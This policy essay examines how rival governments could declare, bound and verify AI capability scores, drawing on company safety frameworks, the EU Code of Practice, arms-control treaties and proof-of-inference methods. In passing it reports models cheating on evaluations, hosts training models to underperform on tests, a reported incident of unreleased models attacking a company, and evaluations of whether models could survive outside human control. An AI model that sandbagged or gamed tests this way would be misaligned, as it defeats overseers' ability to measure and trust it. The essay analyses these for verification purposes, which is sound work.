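Google also sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its danger thresholds, which should be triggered early enough that a model does not cross a danger threshold before the next full assessment. The company can lower the alert thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. If a model crosses a danger threshold and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with, Google aims to share information, possibly including test results, with the appropriate governments. Of the rules described here, this is the closest to a duty to declare a score to a state, but Google only "aims" to do it and decides for itself when the conditions hold.

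OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, provides for an updated report if there are reasonable grounds to think a model's risks are no longer acceptable. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It treats the results of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. A rival government would do well to treat a declared score as a lower bound too.

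In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including testing frequency. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The totals are weak evidence about testing schedules, since a company could have lost most of its marks on other criteria, but they suggest that states should not copy a company framework unchanged.

### The European Union's combination of triggers and dates

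The EU combines triggers with a fixed date in more detail than any of these companies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs the code sends a Model Report on each such model to the regulator, the European AI Office, with its assessment of the risks and its reasons for accepting them. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold.

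The Code lists five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company itself named in advance as undermining its reasoning has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or are about to, for instance through further training, new tools or more test-time compute.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
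- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have materially improved.

The second example covers the gains that a computation trigger misses. The last can require an update even when the model hasn't changed and only the testers have improved. If a rival declared a score of 40 because its testers elicited the model's capabilities poorly, a treaty with this clause would oblige it to correct the score once they improved.

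| Event | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| A new model goes on the market | The AI Office has the report by then, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| The company deliberately changes a model and markets the new version | Full assessment and updated report finished before the change becomes available |
| Any other ground for an update | "A reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of it |
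| The company confirms an update | The AI Office has it within five business days |
| Nothing has forced an earlier update | At least every six months, for the company's most capable models on the market |

The short deadlines mostly apply to the last step, when the company hands over a finished document. If the company did not plan a change, such as customers finding a much better scaffold, it only has to act within a reasonable time. The deadlines for accidents are stricter. A company has two days to report that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A deadline in days is harder to set for a gain in capability, which may emerge gradually from weeks of testing, than for an accident, which usually has a date and a victim. Two governments could still agree on a deadline that runs from the first test result above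 a certain score.

Between full assessments, companies must keep running lighter tests, which can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards. Each company chooses its own trigger points for these tests and justifies them to the AI Office. The drafters suggest basing them on time, training compute, stages of development, test-time compute, who has access to the model or what it can do. A worrying result leads to a broader assessment or a full one. A treaty could do the same, with lighter tests after every notable change and a declared score only when those tests show a real difference.

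The six-monthly rule has three exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. These exceptions save work, but they again make it unclear what a missing update means. The AI Office can ask why no update has arrived, and European law requires the company to answer. A foreign government can also ask, but it cannot compel an answer, so a treaty would need something like the "nothing new" form of the Biological Weapons Convention.

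The Code also requires each Model Report to describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capability. A rival state that received a similar report would know whether to expect much change in that time, though few governments would willingly share such plans.

### Three precedents from arms control

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, also required both scheduled reports and reports of changes. Every six months, each side gave the other full data on its missiles, launchers and bombers, including where they were. Between these exchanges, each side had to report most changes within five days and give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. By early 2023, the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

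The data exchanges and the notifications helped to check each other. An American analyst could take Russia's data for March, add and subtract every change Russia had notified since, and compare the result with the data for September. If the two didn't match, Russia had failed to notify something or had made an error. Inspectors could then examine a sample of the objects themselves, up to 18 times a year, and satellites monitored many of the rest. AI scores can't be reconciled as neatly. Still, if a state declares 40 in January, notifies nothing and declares 70 in July, its rival can reasonably ask when the other 30 tasks became possible and why the state didn't report them.

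New START's half-yearly data exchanges and its notifications of changes both broke down when relations collapsed over Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its half-yearly data in March and most notifications in June. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. A state that no longer wants to cooperate can ignore a duty to report changes as easily as a duty to report on fixed dates.

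The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare plans as well as past activity for many industrial chemicals that could also serve as weapons or ingredients for them. Each member declares what its plants expect to do in the coming year at least 60 days before that year begins. If a plant later plans additional activity, the government must declare it at least five days before it starts. By the end of March, the government also reports what the plants did in the previous year. These rules cover only plants above a set quantity, which is 30 tonnes a year for phosgene, a widely used industrial chemical that armies once used as a weapon.

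Chemical production declarations are a useful model for AI because private companies run most of the plants, and governments collect the figures from them under domestic law. A state could declare each autumn how many large training runs it expects, give five days' notice of any extra one and report the results after the year ends. The model fits AI less well on quantity, because the amount of computation needed to produce a dangerous model falls as methods improve, whereas a threshold of thirty tonnes of phosgene means the same thing in every country and every year.

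The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) changed the event that triggers a state's duty to report a new nuclear facility. Under the original Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements that accompany IAEA inspection agreements, a state normally had to provide design information at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A state could therefore build most of a plant in secret without breaking the rule. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's hidden weapons program, the IAEA's board called for states to provide this information as soon as they decide to build.

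Iran accepted the new version of the rule in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it would go back to the old one. In September 2009, it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain near Fordow. Iran argued that it had given notice early enough under the old rule, while the IAEA maintained that a state could not return to that rule on its own. The two sides largely agreed on what Iran had built but disagreed about when it should have reported it. A treaty on AI would need to specify whether the duty to report begins when a developer decides to train a model, finishes training it, first uses it or releases it.

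A report at the earliest of these moments would give a rival months of warning but no score, because the model wouldn't exist yet. The rival would still learn roughly when the current score will stop being a good guide. Some of these warnings would prove wrong, because developers sometimes abandon or postpone training runs.

### Who decides that a change is material

All of these rules except the purely numerical ones let the party that would have to report decide whether a change is big enough to count. Google's rule depends on whether Google believes a change could undermine its earlier conclusions, and Anthropic's duties begin when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly more capable. A government has stronger reasons than a company to decide that a gain is too small to mention, especially if the gain is in a skill that its armed forces want to keep secret.

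Small changes of wording can widen this freedom. Under the EU Code, a company may skip its six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting "have not changed". OpenAI's framework allows this if capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code has companies run lighter tests continuously at chosen trigger points, while OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them. The published framework is a summary, and the version the AI Office receives may be stricter. But if a company's lawyers can soften a rule that a regulator enforces, a foreign ministry could soften an unenforced rule much further.

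A state can also avoid reporting a large gain by dividing it into small ones. Suppose the trigger is a rise of ten tasks, and a developer improves its model by three tasks every month. If testers compare each version with the one before, no report is ever due, although the model gains 36 tasks in a year. Comparing each version with the last declared one would trigger a report at the fourth update. Google already compares new versions with the last one that went through a full assessment, and a treaty should do the same.

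Supporters of triggers have a good answer to much of this, which is to keep a fixed reporting date as well. If every state must also declare a fresh score every six months, a government that dismisses a gain as immaterial can hide it only until the next date. It must then either declare the higher score and explain why it didn't report the gain earlier, or lie about the score, which is a more definite act than interpreting "material" in its own favor. For this to work, the regular report must rest on new tests, without the EU's exception for unchanged models. It should also date each significant improvement, so that the rival can see which ones should have triggered a notice.

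Fixed reporting dates do not help with a gain that matters at once. A government that crosses a danger threshold in January and keeps quiet until July has the advantage for six months, and its rival may have misjudged a crisis in the meantime. Honestly reporting a gain when it happens is also risky, because the rival learns almost to the day when the breakthrough occurred. That may prompt the rival to speed up its own program or try to steal the model before its owner has secured it. Regular reports make the timing less clear, and a cautious government may prefer them for that reason even if it has nothing to hide.

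## The case for declaring a ceiling with a margin and an expiry date

A government that reports each gain immediately also shows its rival when the gain happened. Declaring a ceiling with an expiry date avoids this. If the January declaration is "no more than 60 of 100 until July" and the model improves from 40 to 55 in March, the declaration still holds and the rival doesn't learn about the gain.

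Testers measure a model on one day, but a rival will need the result on some later day that nobody can predict. If both sides expect the model to improve in the meantime, one of them has to estimate by how much. When a government declares only the score, its rival has to make that estimate with little knowledge of the government's plans, and cautious military planners will tend to assume the worst. A ceiling would instead include the declaring government's own estimate, which can be better because the government knows which scaffolds its engineers are building and which training runs should finish by June.

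The expiry date also helps prevent officials from relying on an outdated score. A score without one can stay in a ministry's files for years, and an official who looks it up during a crisis may not notice its age. If a score expires on July 1 and isn't renewed, the rival state knows on July 2 that it has no valid declaration and should ask for a new one.

### From safety buffers to forecasts

The idea of allowing for later gains comes from work on company safety. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed post-training enhancements such as tools and scaffolds. They concluded that testers should treat any measured capability as a lower bound, and suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by putting protective measures in place at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous.

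Anthropic's first safety policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, and treated the warning threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded one time in ten on half the tasks, and never on the rest, would have met the threshold with an average success rate of 5 percent.

A developer can allow for an expected gain by lowering its threshold or by adding a margin to the measured score, with the same result. If a score of 160 is dangerous and the developer expects a gain of 10, it can act when the measured score reaches 150, or add 10 to the measured score and act when the total reaches 160. Two rival governments may have no agreed threshold to lower, so a declaration between them has to add the margin to the score.

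METR (2024) took the second approach in an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm on its own. Evaluators run the tasks, combine the results into one score, adjust it for further training or for a number of months of elicitation, and compare the result with a threshold. METR included the adjustment because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and so may outsiders, particularly if they steal its weights. Its own small experiment on such gains was inconclusive, and it offered no general formula. It gave only one figure, which was very cautious. METR thought a model that could handle only tasks that take a person less than an hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

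Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, extended the analysis by Davidson and colleagues to try to forecast how quickly post-training enhancements improve. They measured improvement as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training computation to get the same improvement. They called their estimates very rough, said they had relied on a good deal of guesswork, and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on dangerous capabilities themselves and on how well different enhancements combine.

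The size of the margin depends heavily on how enhancements combine. Two techniques that each add 3 points to a score may add 6 together, or hardly more than 3 if they correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns, but left open whether the total gain has a limit. If researchers found such a limit for a fixed model, a government could declare a ceiling for that model without an expiry date. Nobody has found one, so declared ceilings still need expiry dates.

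### Building a margin

In a hypothetical case, a government tests its best model on an open-ended index of ability, and the model scores 150. An index suits this purpose better than a count of tasks out of 100, because adding a margin of 20 to a score of 90 would give an impossible 110. The last ten tasks may also be much harder than the ten before them. METR similarly preferred a continuous, evenly spaced measure because a buffer of a given size should mean roughly the same thing at every level.

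The government starts with measurement error. Its testers run the index several times and find that chance alone moves the result by up to 2 points in either direction, with 95 percent confidence. The model's real level could therefore be 152. Repeated runs do not reveal errors that come from the testers' judgments about scoring. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a *time horizon* of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR had excluded successes that the model got by cheating and had kept seven faulty tasks. If it had included those successes and removed those tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes.

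Results also differ between testers. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues compiled about 102,000 published results. When more than one organization had reported the same measure for the same model, the results differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold about half the time. An error of 2 from one team's repeated runs is therefore probably too small. Only the upper error matters for a ceiling, and it is often the larger one when a model is near the top of a test. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was much less certain on the upper side than on the lower.

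The government then estimates the expected gain at 4 points, based on its engineers' plans and how much its earlier models improved in the six months after testing. Adding the error and the expected gain to the score gives a ceiling of 150 + 2 + 4 = 156. This ceiling assumes the model is not replaced. If a stronger model might replace it before July, the government must either include the successor in the expected gain or agree that the declaration lapses when the successor comes into use.

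Evaluators can include some of the gain in the score itself. METR (2024) proposed that they read the record of every failed attempt and sort the failures by how easily someone could fix them. If the model failed because a bug cut off its instructions, or because it refused a task that a little more training would make it accept, evaluators may count the attempt as a success. If it misunderstood a difficult technical idea, the attempt still counts as a failure. The adjusted score includes what another team could quickly achieve. METR described these categories as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

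The last part of the margin allows for unusually large gains and for methods that nobody has invented yet. The ceiling of 156 includes nothing for either. If 4 points is the average gain, many gains will be larger. Suppose gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error of 2 marks a 95 percent range. The model then has about a 26 percent chance of exceeding 156 by the end of the period. The government would have to declare about 159 to reduce this chance to 5 percent. The extra 3 points cover only the kind of variation seen in past gains. Past gains cannot show how much a new method would add, so the government must choose that allowance by judgment or rely on cancelling the declaration if such a method appears.

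| Part of the declaration | How the government estimates it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | Tests with the best available elicitation | 150 |
| Measurement error | Repeated runs, and comparison between testing teams | 2 |
| Expected gain in six months | Gains of earlier models, and current plans | 4 |
| **Ceiling until July 1** | | **156** |
| Optional allowance for larger gains | Spread of past gains | 3, for a ceiling of 159 |
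| Optional allowance for unknown methods | Judgment | No basis for a figure |

The margin depends on the expiry date. If scores keep rising by 4 points every six months, the simple ceiling would be 154 for a three-month declaration and 160 for a one-year declaration. A government can offer its rival a tight ceiling if it is willing to test often, or a looser one that lasts longer. It could also declare a rising series, such as 154 until April 1 and 156 until July 1.

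A declaration can also end early. If testers run the index again in April and get 158, the ceiling of 156 is void, and the government must tell its rival and issue a new one. Chance will cause some false alarms. With the measurement error in the example, a model whose real level is 155.5 would score above 156 in nearly a third of tests. False alarms do little harm, because the government only has to make its next declaration sooner than planned.

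### A ceiling that METR calculated

METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led to a dated ceiling, though for a company's models rather than a state's. In November 2025, METR wanted to know whether anything OpenAI might develop over the following six months could automate AI research or survive on its own outside human control. It simulated many projections, each using plausible values for the model's current time horizon and for how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models were growing. Each projection started from a date 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally for that long. METR set the ceiling at the value that only 2.5 percent of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

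This was about five times the measured value. Much of the difference came from uncertainty, since METR's 95 percent range for the model's current time horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. On METR's long-term trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, the measured 2 hours 42 minutes would have grown to just under 5 hours in six months. On the faster trend, in which they doubled every four months, it would have grown to just over 7.5 hours.

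METR judged that most reasonable ways of making the projection would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its final limit. The ceiling was useful despite the wide margin, because METR believed that dangerous models would need to be more capable than that. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the figure, which a rival state would not get. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. Even with OpenAI's help, METR's conclusion applied only if no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation broke the trend.

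### Who still requires a margin

Google has the clearest rule among the leading companies, since the gap between its alert thresholds and its danger thresholds serves as a margin. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with informal staff forecasts of how much its models would improve before the next round of tests. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, which is a good reason to add a margin but does not determine how large it should be.

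The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin but lets signatories choose its size. Before a signatory decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it must allow for capability gains after the assessment, inadequate elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, bases the margin on the degree of uncertainty but also gives no number. METR does not present the template as its own recommendation.

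The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires companies to make forecasts. Companies sort risks into tiers, often by capability, and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. This resembles a ceiling, except that it fixes the level and estimates the date. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. It may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. At least once a year, the company must also check whether its safety framework suits the models it expects to develop and sell over the next 12 months. Two governments could likewise attach a probability to a ceiling and declare, for example, a 90 percent chance that no model will score above 160 before March.

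The Code's six-monthly update is its closest equivalent to an expiry date, but the update has exceptions, whereas a declared ceiling would always expire on its stated date.

### Stating the triggers in advance

A new score above the ceiling should void a declaration, but a government can avoid getting one by not running the test. Agreed conditions for a new test would make this harder. The framework behind *Evaluation Cards* includes an item for stating in advance what would trigger a re-evaluation and how evaluators would carry it out. In the invented example, the government could promise to run the index again if its engineers adopt a new scaffold, if the largest budget for test-time compute doubles, or if the test's designers revise the tasks. It would then have less freedom to decide in April that a new scaffold is too minor to require a new test.

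Reuel and colleagues based their framework on a review of 52 papers and also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They designed the standard to be permissive, so evaluators can leave items blank. The online tool that displays the cards lacks a field for some items, but it has a voluntary one where a developer can state that a model or test is still maintained, is out of use or has a successor. Such an entry would at least warn readers about an old score, though it does not set an expiry date in advance.

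The project's data suggest that governments should not rely on voluntary reporting. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test in the collection, only one party had reported results. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to reproduce the result. Companies leave out these settings even when they want people to believe their scores, and a government with military secrets would probably leave out more. An agreement between states would therefore have to make the triggers compulsory.

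### Can a rival rely on the margin?

The most serious objection is that past gains may not predict the effect of a new method. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's 2026 update estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold. Over six months, they would grow by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 1.8. A government that had based its margin on the older trend would have set its ceiling too low, even if it had been honest and there had been no dramatic breakthrough.

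A short expiry period limits how long such an error can last, and a compulsory re-test after a new method appears may catch it sooner. Neither helps a rival that relies on the ceiling in the weeks before anyone has tested the new method. A ceiling is therefore least reliable for sudden jumps, which are what a rival most wants to know about. Past gains are a better guide to slow improvement through better scaffolds and further training.

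A government can protect itself against this objection by adding a large margin, but its rival may then learn very little. If the government declares 200 instead of 156, it will almost certainly keep its promise. Whether the figure is still useful depends on what the rival needs to know. If only a model scoring above 220 could break into a well-defended power grid, a ceiling of 200 rules out such an attack. If a score of 155 is enough, the rival can't rule it out even with the tighter ceiling of 156. The government can reduce this problem by declaring each part separately: a score of 150, an error of 2 and an expected gain of 4. A rival that considers the expected gain too high or too low can then substitute its own figure. However, the government also reveals its current score, which it may have hoped to hide behind the ceiling.

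Governments may also set the margin dishonestly. A government that wants to deter an attack might inflate the margin to look stronger, while one that wants to avoid alarm or a race might shrink it. Governments could manipulate the score in the same way. METR warns evaluators that a significant drop in a model's score after they exclude or repeat some runs is evidence that someone has gamed the test.

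Supporters of ceilings can reply that a record of re-tests shows whether earlier margins held. METR recommends that evaluators formally declare their margin sufficient, and that someone later compare the projected performance with the actual result. Ideally, a separate team would also try to improve the model's score. In the invented example, if each ceiling the government declares has a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that three or more out of ten fail is about 1 percent. A rival that sees three failures can conclude that the margins are too small, whether from dishonesty or poor forecasting, and add its own allowance to the next declaration.

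Inflated margins are harder to expose because re-tests never exceed the ceiling. An honest government would also have about a 60 percent chance of staying under its ceilings ten times in a row, so the rival has to look at how far below the ceiling the re-tests fall. With a ceiling of 159 and an average gain of 4, re-tests of the same model should score around 154, about 5 points below the ceiling. If they average 15 points below, the government is either inflating its ceilings or forecasting badly.

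Building such a record from ten half-yearly declarations would take five years, and the methods that produced the early gains may be obsolete by then. Declaring ceilings for several tests at once would produce more data, but a single new method could push scores past all of them, so the results would not be independent evidence. The two governments could start building the record sooner by applying their formula to older public models. For each model, they would calculate the ceiling the formula would have given at release and compare it with what people later got the model to do.

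The record also depends on honest re-tests. A government that shrank its margin in January could understate the July score as well, and its record would look perfect. To rule this out, the rival would need its own measurements or a right to demand a re-test under agreed conditions.

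## The case for re-testing or slower-moving measures in place of more frequent scores

Under a calendar, a trigger or a ceiling, the government that declares a score also runs the test. More frequent reports from careless or dishonest testers only produce more bad figures, and even after a careful, honest report, engineers can improve the model the following week. People who doubt that any schedule can fix these problems have proposed two remedies. One is a right to re-test, which lets the rival or a neutral team measure the model. The other is to declare something besides scores, such as computing capacity, which changes more slowly, or the rate of progress, which gives earlier warning.

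### The terms of a re-test

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow gave each side a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, as less remained to inspect. New START allowed 18 a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at other declared sites. An inspection team gave at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing. The host then had to stop moving weapons out of that site.

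New START inspectors didn't need grounds for suspicion to carry out an inspection, and an AI agreement would do well to copy this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection", but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. One likely reason is that the demand amounts to a public accusation. A government could use one of its six yearly re-tests without accusing anyone.

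The right re-test quota depends on how much cheating the rival wants to catch. Suppose a government declares 20 scores a year and understates four of them. A rival that re-tests three at random has about a 51 percent chance of picking at least one of the four, and re-testing six raises the chance to about 79 percent. But each re-test ties up the host's chips and staff and may reveal a little more about the model, so the host will want a low quota.

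Missile inspectors gave little notice because a host could drive a missile away. A host can replace an AI model within minutes, or spend a day training it to do badly on the test, so even 32 hours' notice would be too long. The agreement could solve this by requiring the host to hand over, within an hour of a request, a *hash* of every model its leading developers are using. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Testers could therefore detect a changed model even if the test started two weeks later, once they had built a good scaffold.

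The host could also keep a frozen copy of each declared model, so that testers can try later methods on it. Anti-doping agencies do this with athletes' samples, which they may store for ten years. When the International Olympic Committee re-examined samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games with newer methods, it caught more than 100 athletes whom the first tests had cleared. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, so storage is cheap. The host would also have to keep the old scaffold and software, or nobody could repeat the original test.

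A frozen copy lets a rival find out why a score has risen. In a hypothetical case, a state declares 40 on the intrusion test in January, and its best model scores 80 in September. Three re-tests would separate the causes of the increase.

| Re-test in September | Score | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| January's model with January's methods | 40 | The declaration was accurate |
| January's model with September's methods | 62 | Better use of the same model added 22 tasks |
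| September's model with September's methods | 80 | Further training or a new model added 18 more |

If the first re-test had given 60 instead, the January declaration would have been too low from the start. Without the frozen copy, the rival could not tell these cases apart.

A frozen copy doesn't help if the state never declared the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, describes a related problem at companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, although some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. A right to re-test would therefore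 have to cover the strongest model in use, whether or not the state had declared it.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

No state has a right to re-test another state's models. The closest practice is the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors in late 2026. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent evaluators.

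Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company compared this to regulators placing resident examiners inside large banks, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on risk.

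A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

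| Assessor and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say whether it finds them justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and monitoring systems | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
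| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but considered the promise unmet.

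The worst of these terms for a rival state would be Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because a rival has no other good way to learn what those models can do. A treaty should also avoid Apollo's restriction, which bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce's staff can ask OpenAI for more access as they work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This term is also worth copying, because a rival could learn a good deal from a list of refusals.

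These assessors mostly study whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, and none of them has the job of checking a declared capability score. They also work by invitation, which a company can decline to renew, so a treaty would have to oblige each government to secure access to private companies under its own law.

It might be easier for two governments to admit the same neutral team than to admit each other's officials. In METR's pilot in early 2026, four competing companies each gave it their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working out an answer). METR reported that almost nothing it had to leave out affected its conclusions. But Beijing would be very unlikely to accept METR, a Californian nonprofit, as neutral, and no obvious alternative has the same experience.

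### What a re-test could expose

A government that lets a rival's testers near its best model risks having the weights copied, which would give the rival the model itself. Even without the weights, testers could learn how the model works, and the transcripts of a long test could help the rival train its own model to imitate it, a practice called distillation. American policymakers already worry about distillation. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, included help for companies against foreign distillation among 23 proposals on AI that automates AI research.

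The rival also has secrets to protect. If its intrusion test uses software flaws that only its spies know about, the host can learn about those flaws by watching the test.

Resistance can be strong even when the parliament of a country friendly to the United States asks for a report rather than a model. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused because the material could speed up other developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11.

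New START's negotiators dealt with a similar conflict over warheads. An inspector could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host covered them first so that the inspector learned the number and not the design. The equivalent for AI would be a test that runs in the host's own data center and releases only the final score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices attached to AI chips that could do this without showing the tester the weights or the developer the questions. Hiding the questions also makes it harder to train a model to fail them.

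### Proving which model took the test

If the rival cannot inspect the model, it needs another way to know that the model being tested is the declared one. A *cryptographic commitment* partly solves this problem. When a government declares a score, it also hands over a hash of the model's weights, and it cannot later substitute another model without changing the hash. But it could still show the right file while a weaker model answers the questions.

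One way to rule this out is to run the test in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that signs a statement of exactly what it ran. In the protocol in *Attestable Audits* (2025), the environment runs the test on the model and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of both. This requires special hardware, but no lengthy mathematical proof. However, Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the rival has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If China re-tested an American model, the manufacturer would probably be an American company.

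The alternative is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone prove to a checker that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret parts. Anthropic and academic partners released one such system, FlashProve, in November 2026. It lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use.

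FlashProve requires a lot of computation for everyday use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it needed about 72 times as much work per chip as ordinary use of the same model, and 94 times under the heaviest load. The developer first commits to the model, a one-time step that takes about 39 minutes. A single H100 chip can then prove about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify.

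Proving an occasional re-test would take modest time and storage. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the model handles 200,000 tokens on each, or 20 million in all. At FlashProve's speed, one chip would need about two days to prove them. In blocks of 1,024 tokens, the proofs would fill about 370 gigabytes, and one computer would need nearly four days to check them. Long transcripts may need more time and storage than this simple scaling suggests, but any government that builds advanced AI has thousands of such chips.

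The rival could also check only a sample. If the host used the wrong model on 20 of the 100 tasks, a rival that demanded proofs for ten randomly chosen tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of catching it. The host would have to commit to all its answers before the rival chose the ten.

The technology is still immature. Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, and does not promise that the code matches the protocol it proved secure. Song also points out that systems like FlashProve prove what a whole-number version of the model would answer, whereas companies run their models with rounded decimals, and the two versions' answers can diverge over long texts. Two governments could avoid this problem by using the whole-number version for both the declared score and the re-test.

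Methods that need less computation offer weaker guarantees. Song's own system works with models as companies run them, but checks only a random sample of the computation. At its default setting, a cheat that affects just under half of the computation can go undetected every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove one by a 7-billion-parameter model. The newer method saves this time by assuming that different computations leave distinguishable traces inside the model, and a state with a large budget might find a way around that.

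None of these methods shows that the score reflects the model's full capability. A host could train the declared model to fail on intrusion tasks, commit to that version, and then truthfully prove that it scored 40. The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) helps a little by having the developer commit to the model before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. But a developer who knows the general subject can still weaken the model in advance. Proof of identity is most valuable for a frozen copy that the host committed to when it declared the score, because the host could not have known then which methods testers would later try.

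### Declaring computing capacity

A state could declare how much computing capacity it has instead of opening its models to outsiders. A large data center takes a year or more to build, so a six-month-old figure is still roughly right. Satellites can help check the figure because a data center that size uses as much electricity as a city.

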